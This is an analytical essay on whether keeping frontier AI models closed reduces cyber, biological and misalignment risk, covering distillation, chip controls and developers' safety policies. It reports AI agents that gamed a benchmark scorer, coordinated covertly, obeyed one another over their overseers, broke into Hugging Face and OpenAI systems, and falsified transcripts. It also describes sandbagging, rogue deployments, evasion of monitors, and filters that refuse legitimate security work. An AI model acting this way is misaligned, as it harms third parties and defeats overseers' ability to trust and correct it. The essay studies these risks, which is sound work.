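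Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. If software contains so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, defenders could fix thousands and still leave attackers with plenty of others. But Anthropic's ledger marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security startup AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Duplicates waste effort, and VulnCheck treats them as a failure, but they also suggest that different searchers often find the same flaws. If so, fixing those flaws takes opportunities away from attackers.

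A fix protects nobody until people install it. Publishing one can even help attackers by revealing where the flaw was, as Mozilla's fixes did for GLM-5.3. So defenders also have to distribute and install fixes faster, especially on equipment that organisations rarely update.

### Whether smaller models could have found the same flaws

If cheap open models can find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, defenders did not need early access to it, and withholding it kept little from attackers. AISLE made a version of this argument, claiming that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

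AISLE's test was easier than the original task because AISLE showed the models the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it within large programs. Many of the small models also failed to recognise when the flaw had already been fixed, so they would produce many false alarms if run on a whole program. AISLE's result shows that small models can be useful for part of the job, but not that they could replace Mythos Preview.

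Experience with curl is better evidence that the advance in finding flaws was modest. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they received five findings from Mythos Preview in the spring. Only one was a real security flaw, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

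Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported that the number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations published was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Part of the increase may have come from spending, since up to $100 million in free use allowed the partners to search far more code than before. An older model might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

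Epoch AI found a much clearer advance in writing exploits. On an index of about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Sceptics who had found the two models equally good were using results from an early version of Mythos Preview or from tests too easy to separate them.

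Defenders can often fix a flaw without building the working exploit that an attacker needs. This makes Anthropic's restriction easier to justify, because defenders can do much of their work with public models while developers withhold the ability that attackers need most. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a public tool for scanning and fixing code, users fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7. Most were companies working on their own software, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers to make the fixes.

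Still, defenders are worse off when they cannot write exploits. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, which may be why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies that tested the model, also found that it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. This helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

### Defenders without special access

A few hundred organisations can protect many people besides their own staff, because a fix in Windows or Linux reaches everyone who installs it. But they cannot set up a hospital's network safely or check software a small company wrote for itself. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the best available security tools, but in early June about 200 had access to Mythos Preview.

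Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI also decides which security researchers and organisations may use its less restricted models. This vetting gives the two companies considerable influence over who can defend themselves well, and small organisations are less likely to have the contacts or staff to apply.

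Defenders outside the programme could use Fable 5, but its filters interfere with security work by passing requests they detect as being about hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8. At the launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who write essays or analyse spreadsheets, so the share must be much higher for security teams. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the filters might divert some legitimate security work. A defender may even have to use an open-weight model because a closed one refuses to help, as Hugging Face's investigators found when they looked into a break-in at the company.

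Sudden changes in access are another problem. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the June order forced it to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 abruptly. It also said that the technique behind the order had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. If so, the order withheld little from attackers while taking Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to find and fix flaws.

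### Why biology is different

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer, because a vaccine must be developed, tested, manufactured and distributed. In Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models, Amodei argued that capable models might let attackers use widely available materials to quickly turn viruses into weapons that could cause a pandemic. He said defence would take years even in the best case, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. Pilz and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that biotechnology might favour attackers so strongly that even a better model would not be enough to defend against an attacker using a worse one.

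Amodei presented this imbalance as a worry that developers should test, not as an established fact. If he is right, a lead of about six months is far too short to prepare a full defence. If preparations took three years, people would be exposed for two and a half years after open-weight models caught up.

Defenders therefore have to start before a closed model becomes dangerous, and choose measures that do not depend on knowing which virus to expect. Toner's examples include checking DNA orders, developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding systems for detecting outbreaks. She thought the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. Her evidence was OpenAI's statement about Deep Research, a tool released in February 2025, that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such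 help. If she was right, defenders have had nearly two years of warning.

A short delay might still be worth more in biology than in hacking, because a pandemic would do much more harm. Greenblatt's very uncertain estimate is 100,000 deaths a year. At that rate, a six-month delay by every developer would prevent about 50,000 expected deaths, even if nobody used the time to prepare.

The restrictions also affect the scientists who would develop the defences. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, although it knew many were harmless. It planned to give a few researchers access without those filters and to narrow the filters for everyone else later. Defences in biology may take years to develop, so keeping the best model from most vaccine researchers for even a few months could use up some of the time the restriction was supposed to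 provide.

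## How closed models help open-weight developers catch up

Open-weight developers learn from the closed models they can access, most directly through distillation, or training on those models' outputs. The more they rely on closed models, the more time a closed developer gains by keeping its best model private. This weakens the redundancy argument, which depends on the assumption that open-weight models would have arrived at the same time whatever closed developers did.

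### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker model, called the student, on the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts on whatever the student is supposed to learn and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. The developer then discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the remaining ones token by token. This adjusts the student's weights until it responds to similar prompts much as the teacher would.

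Learning this way takes less computing power than learning from scratch because good examples take a lot of computing power to produce. If the student solves a certain kind of problem once in 200 attempts, it needs about 200 attempts on its own to get one success to learn from. A teacher that solves half of these problems needs about two, because its developer has already done the training that made it better at them.

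In a small demonstration, *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%, so most of the gain came from seeing the working. The worked solutions helped much less on a harder mathematics test, where the model scored 12% to 16% with them and 11% with questions and answers alone.

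### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

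Some later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) names seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
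| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

OpenAI made a similar complaint on September 30. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI says it first saw the activity in early July. Ruberry (2026) identifies the accused company as Moonshot in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's commerce ministry called later American allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but it objects to companies distilling a competitor's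 model without permission.

Outsiders cannot check the counts because only Anthropic and OpenAI can see the traffic, and both compete with the companies they accuse. But there is some independent evidence of the practice. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, and company and government documents, which showed Chinese organisations finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on the output of American models.

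It is harder to tell how much distillation contributed to any one model. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Some researchers saw no evidence for this and pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable is also unlikely to explain most of K3's ability, because Moonshot released K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic had switched Fable off for part of that time. In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, but mostly the older Opus models.

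### How much time distillation saves

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage says he has seen no good analysis of how many months distillation saves. The best available estimate is of the computing power it saves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer get close to the broad abilities of the leading models with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Chinese developers could realistically face a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

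The evidence behind this estimate is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, the saving was several-fold on a graduate-level science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Because the saving varies so much between subjects, it is a poor guide to general ability. Small models also learn less from distillation. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

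A saving in computing power can be converted roughly into time. Suppose a developer's effective computing power, meaning its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods, grows by a factor of *g* each year. If distillation cuts the computing power needed by a factor of *k*, then:

years saved = log *k* / log *g*

A threefold saving is equivalent to six months of growth at a ninefold annual rate, or about nine and a half months at a fourfold rate. These rates are invented, and the results are probably too high because the formula assumes that distillation brings savings at every stage of training.

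*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation mostly gives a model a good start. The largest gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to learn from its own attempts at that stage, so another model's answers are of little use. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any worked examples to start from, which worked but was less efficient. The post also points out that Chinese developers could pay experts at home to write examples, as American companies do, and suggests that they use American models mainly because it is cheaper.

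Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, makes a similar point about reinforcement learning in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' results, but he was responding to the February figures. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, compared with 20 billion in a similar dataset for Olmo 3. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long, it collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But more text does not guarantee a better student model, and Lambert notes that some teacher models' answers unexpectedly make a student worse.

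Closed models can also speed up reinforcement learning. The Zyphra post says the hard part is building varied practice tasks that a model cannot cheat on, and it assumes developers do this work themselves. But according to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its practice tasks, and DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, which gives the model being trained feedback on its own attempts. Access to closed models therefore probably saves some time even if the sceptics are right about copied answers, but no published evidence supports a particular number of months.

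### How withholding a model changes the baseline

If an open-weight developer would distill a closed model to build its own, the open-weight model's release date depends partly on whether the closed model is released. Marginal-risk calculations normally treat that date as fixed when they compare a closed model with the attacker's best alternative, which is usually an open-weight model.

In the earlier invented example, withholding the closed model prevents one successful attack every two months, or three before the open model catches up after six months. If the open developer needs nine months because it cannot distil the closed model, attackers must use the weaker open model for three more months, which prevents another 1.5 successful attacks. A company that assumed the open model would still catch up in six months would underestimate the benefit of withholding its model by a third.

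Some evidence suggests that withholding a model keeps distillers away. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never released to the public. Ordinary testing before a release also delays competitors' access to a model's outputs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that if Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days passed before the public could use Fable.

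A developer may also be able to sell a model while preventing competitors from copying one dangerous ability. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. By October, GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in hacking, though distillation may not have been the reason. The case still shows how a competitor's weaker safeguards can undo the delay. If another company sells an equally capable model without such protection, the extra 1.5 successes in the example still happen.

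Filtering a single subject out of a model's answers may not be enough either. Anthropic found in its experiments that distillation can help a model trained on such answers reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning skills carry over. If so, withholding the whole model would delay open-weight developers more than refusing certain requests would.

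Developers can keep selling a model but hide its full reasoning. Anthropic now does this by having Claude show only a summary. *The Distillation Game* found that training on summaries improved the student model, but less than training on full reasoning did. Blocking access altogether is very difficult. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, for example, bought transcripts from vendors who had saved other people's conversations with Claude. Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is almost impossible as long as companies sell access to their best models.

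### Ideas, staff and stolen weights

Competitors can learn that a model is possible even when its developer withholds it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, several other developers built their own reasoning models within months. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of collecting o1's reasoning to build R1, so it isn't clear how much of this work was independent. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, even though little about the program was public.

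Defenders learned about Mythos Preview's capabilities from published test results, but those results also showed other developers what a model could do. A company could keep that information from other developers only by withholding the results, which would leave defenders without a warning.

Competitors also learn from published research and from staff who change jobs. Epoch AI doubts that this makes up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently cannot simply copy what works. Closed developers also learn from the papers that open-weight developers publish.

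Theft of the weights would eliminate the delay. A thief would get all of a model's abilities without training anything, and could run it without the developer's external filters. Even a model as large as Beam would fit on a portable drive. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a Mistral model. The recent accusations against Chinese companies concern outputs rather than stolen weights, and OpenAI said that the people behind the campaign it disrupted had not broken its encryption or got into a database.

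Restricting who can use a model does not protect its weights from theft, so a developer that withholds a model for safety also has to secure the weights. If they were stolen, the model would not necessarily become open-weight. A government would have good reason to keep the weights to itself, but a criminal or activist might post them online.

### Research and chips in China

Open-weight developers would make progress without this help. DeepSeek invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and a method of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Lambert considers the Chinese companies' systems for reinforcement learning excellent. Training methods also keep getting more efficient, so a company without access to a closed model could eventually match today's closed models if it had enough chips.

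China is short of chips because the United States restricts exports of the best ones and Chinese factories cannot replace them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies have partly avoided the restrictions by smuggling chips and renting them abroad. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was possible because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

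A new rule closed much of that gap on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now require a licence if they are for a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parent companies. The rule also requires licences to export such chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exception for many American companies operating there.

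Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects to need twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each of its models trails the closed ones by three months on release day, and closed models improve steadily. Moonshot's lag would then grow from three months to nine between six-monthly releases, averaging six, or from three to fifteen between yearly releases, averaging nine. Other open-weight developers might release better models in the meantime, so the overall gap between open-weight and closed models would probably grow by less, unless those developers lost computing power too.

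Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts a possible lag of up to nine months. Anthropic, which lobbies for tighter controls, thinks stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip restrictions could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

It will be hard to tell how much each measure contributes. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to the new chip rule and American companies' stronger defences against distillation. But the rule had been in force for only a week, so it probably explains little of the delay so far.

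The two measures also affect each other. A company with fewer chips has more reason to distil, and the documents Reuters reviewed suggest that Chinese organisations are already using the outputs of American models to make up for a shortage of chips. Distillation cannot replace chips entirely, because training the new model still requires them. But as chips become scarcer, an open-weight developer stands to lose more when a closed developer keeps its best model private.

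## Testing for dangers that arise inside the developer

If a model might break out of its developer's test and damage other people's computers, preventing the accident prevents the harm, however many open-weight models people can download. The redundancy argument doesn't apply here because it depends on attackers switching to open-weight models when they cannot use closed ones, and nobody makes that choice in an accident.

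### Why these risks add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster next year and open systems have a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, so that a disaster from one makes a disaster from the other neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9%

If the closed developer halves its own risk to 1%, the total risk falls to 5.95%. Its precautions remove 0.95 percentage points, compared with a full point if there were no open systems. Open systems reduce the value of those precautions by only a twentieth, because there is a 5% chance that open systems would have caused a disaster anyway.

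Even that small reduction applies only to disasters that cannot recur, such as human extinction. For harms that can recur, such as serious break-ins, it makes more sense to count the expected number of disasters, because two are worse than one. That number falls from 0.07 to 0.06, which is the full benefit.

For a disaster that can happen only once, the benefit depends on how the two risks are related:

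| Relationship between the risks | Total with closed risk at 2% | Total with closed risk at 1% | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 7% | 6% | 1 |
| They are independent | 6.9% | 5.95% | 0.95 |
| Closed systems cause a disaster only if open ones do too | 5% | 5% | 0 |

Risks can overlap when they have a common cause, as in the bottom row. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems during security tests built by the same partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the tests to the open internet. If a partner like this worked for several developers, one mistake could cause accidents at all of them. Containing a single developer's model would then achieve less than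 the figures for independent risks indicate, but correcting the shared mistake would protect all the developers.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

The best-documented accident of this kind happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could write exploits. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what they could do, and ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model drove most of what followed.

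OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training runs two months earlier, in May, when agents (copies of a model that work through tasks on their own) began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software. OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They also found a way through the service to the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but when the agents' activity crashed the service on July 4, the leaders who dealt with the crash did not know how significant the team's findings were. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted its security tests.

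By July 8 the agents had set up a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on it over the following days. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but gave the others useful information.

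On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. Over the next two days, agents got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then turned to OpenAI's network, and by July 19 they had full control of a research cluster. OpenAI began investigating only after a security alert that day. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion into its servers and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face what it had found and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

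The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents had worked out within hours how to produce the expected answers. But they assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had found each answer in the intended way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

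OpenAI blames several habits the models picked up in training. Training had sometimes rewarded elaborate cheating, and the models rarely gave up on impossible tasks. OpenAI thinks that training some agents to work in teams also taught others to cooperate when they were not supposed to. Agents accepted instructions from one another too readily. One paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

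Testing had already detected one of these habits, cheating. Twelve days before the agents created their new board, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR's examples included extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The test did not show how far a large group of agents would go in cheating.

### Whether the testing itself was at fault

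OpenAI's models broke into another company while OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards, and a sceptic could reasonably argue that this testing caused the break-in. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But cancelling the tests would not have removed the underlying problem, because the agents had started getting around their restrictions during training, before the tests began.

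OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not applied them to these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That claim is somewhat flattering, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Wijk and colleagues also examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. The agents reasoned about fooling the scorer rather than people, but monitors cannot be fully reliable if models can alter the records that the monitors read.

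The independent investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of activity and did not check OpenAI's separate report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they said it had removed nothing important beyond what they noted in the text. Neither METR nor Redwood Research took payment for the work.

### The clean-up and its consequences

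Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. After American models refused to help, it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*.

In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls the refusals the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders.

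OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, and on August 26 its largest planned training run was still on hold. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests, OpenAI now requires that the model's written reasoning be monitored. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

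Other tests have gone wrong too. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in one test, and Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute no longer allows such access by default. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

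Developers can also overlook accidents for months. One of the four incidents involving Anthropic's test partner took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some of the relevant transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Such accidents therefore seem rare relative to the number of tasks models perform, but developers now run so many tasks that even very rare failures will occasionally happen.

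### Risks from internal use

A rule that required testing only before public release would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Companies also use models themselves long before customers can. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Fable's release, which gives an idea of how long this period can last. In mid-July, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally.

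A misbehaving model inside an AI company may be close to its most damaging targets. Agents that write code or run experiments may be able to reach training systems, security tools or the weights of unreleased models. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment.

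Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developer intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the kinds of misalignment it examined are more likely to cause a catastrophe through Anthropic's own use of its models than through customers' use. If Anthropic is right, restricting customers' access addresses the smaller part of this danger.

Using models for AI research creates further risks. A misaligned agent could insert a hidden fault into the code that trains its successor. It could also deliberately do slightly worse on many safety tasks, which Anthropic calls "diffuse sandbagging". Each result might look like an ordinary mistake, but together they could leave the company with weak protections and too much confidence in them.

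Even a well-behaved model could cause trouble by speeding up research. Suppose a company expects its next big advance in six months and needs all of that time to prepare tests and security. If AI doubles the speed of its research, the advance may arrive in three months, when the preparations are only half finished. The company could use AI to speed up the preparations too, but some, such as watching how a model behaves over long periods, may be hard to shorten.

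METR has tried to find out how close Anthropic is to this situation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. Evidence that informs the public can also help competitors, as with the published test results for Mythos Preview.

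### What tests have changed and what they cannot settle

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

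This decision did not depend on whether an attacker could find an equally good model elsewhere, because a model that deceives its users or exceeds its authority can harm people who meant no harm. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could still have increased the risk to businesses if they had switched to an open-weight model that behaved even worse. That seems unlikely, because they could keep using OpenAI's existing models. The decision also did little about risks inside OpenAI, where staff had already been running the model to test it.

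Tests are less useful for showing that a model is safe. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

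Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it but did neither. Its most worrying implication is that the low rating could become outdated as soon as models improve. If the models' limited ability is the main protection, each more capable model weakens it, and the company needs better safeguards before that model arrives.

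Measuring the limits of a model's ability is also getting harder. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its ability. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate major research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to show further improvement.

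Tests of behaviour have a different weakness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. OpenAI had strong grounds for shelving a model that failed its alignment tests, but a pass would have been much weaker evidence that the model was safe.

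### Is it futile for one company to contain its models?

OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon reach abilities comparable to those used in the Hugging Face attack. If similar models can then misbehave on anybody's computer, containing OpenAI's own models might seem futile.

By the earlier arithmetic, containment at one company has almost no benefit only when a disaster from elsewhere is almost certain. If open systems had a 50% chance of causing a disaster that can happen only once, halving the closed system's 2% risk would still cut the overall risk by half a percentage point. If they had a 95% chance, it would cut the overall risk by only 0.05 points. Preventing an accident that can happen repeatedly, such as a break-in, keeps its full benefit even if others happen elsewhere.

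A model may also be more dangerous inside a leading developer than it would be elsewhere. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its tests, which few users of open-weight models could afford. A long hacking run with GLM-5.2 cost $46 in the British tests, so even 10,000 such runs would cost $460,000. Most users also don't have the next leading model's weights and training systems on the same network as their agents.

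The lessons one company learns from containing its models can also protect others. OpenAI reported the previously unknown flaws in its software service to the vendor, which could then fix them for other customers. OpenAI also warned anyone running large numbers of agents to watch for impossible tasks and unexpected communication between agents. Developers of closed models usually encounter such problems first, so people who run open-weight models may have a few months to learn from them.

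The objection raises a fair point about priorities, because in the original example, halving the open systems' 5% risk would lower the total risk by 2.45 percentage points, more than twice as much as halving the closed system's 2% risk. But a closed developer can directly reduce only the risk from its own system, since it doesn't control how other people run open-weight models.

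## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and the European Union have each written a version of the redundancy argument into their rules for deciding how carefully to treat a new model. The rules differ mainly in how much a developer may weaken its protections when another developer releases a dangerous model.

### Anthropic's old and new promises

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would put specified safeguards in place, or pause development if it could not do so. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic activated the third, ASL-3, in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons.

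Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which grew over time, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. But this exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

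In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, explaining that it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available before the results. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research institute RAND calls its highest security level, which aims to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, "currently not possible".

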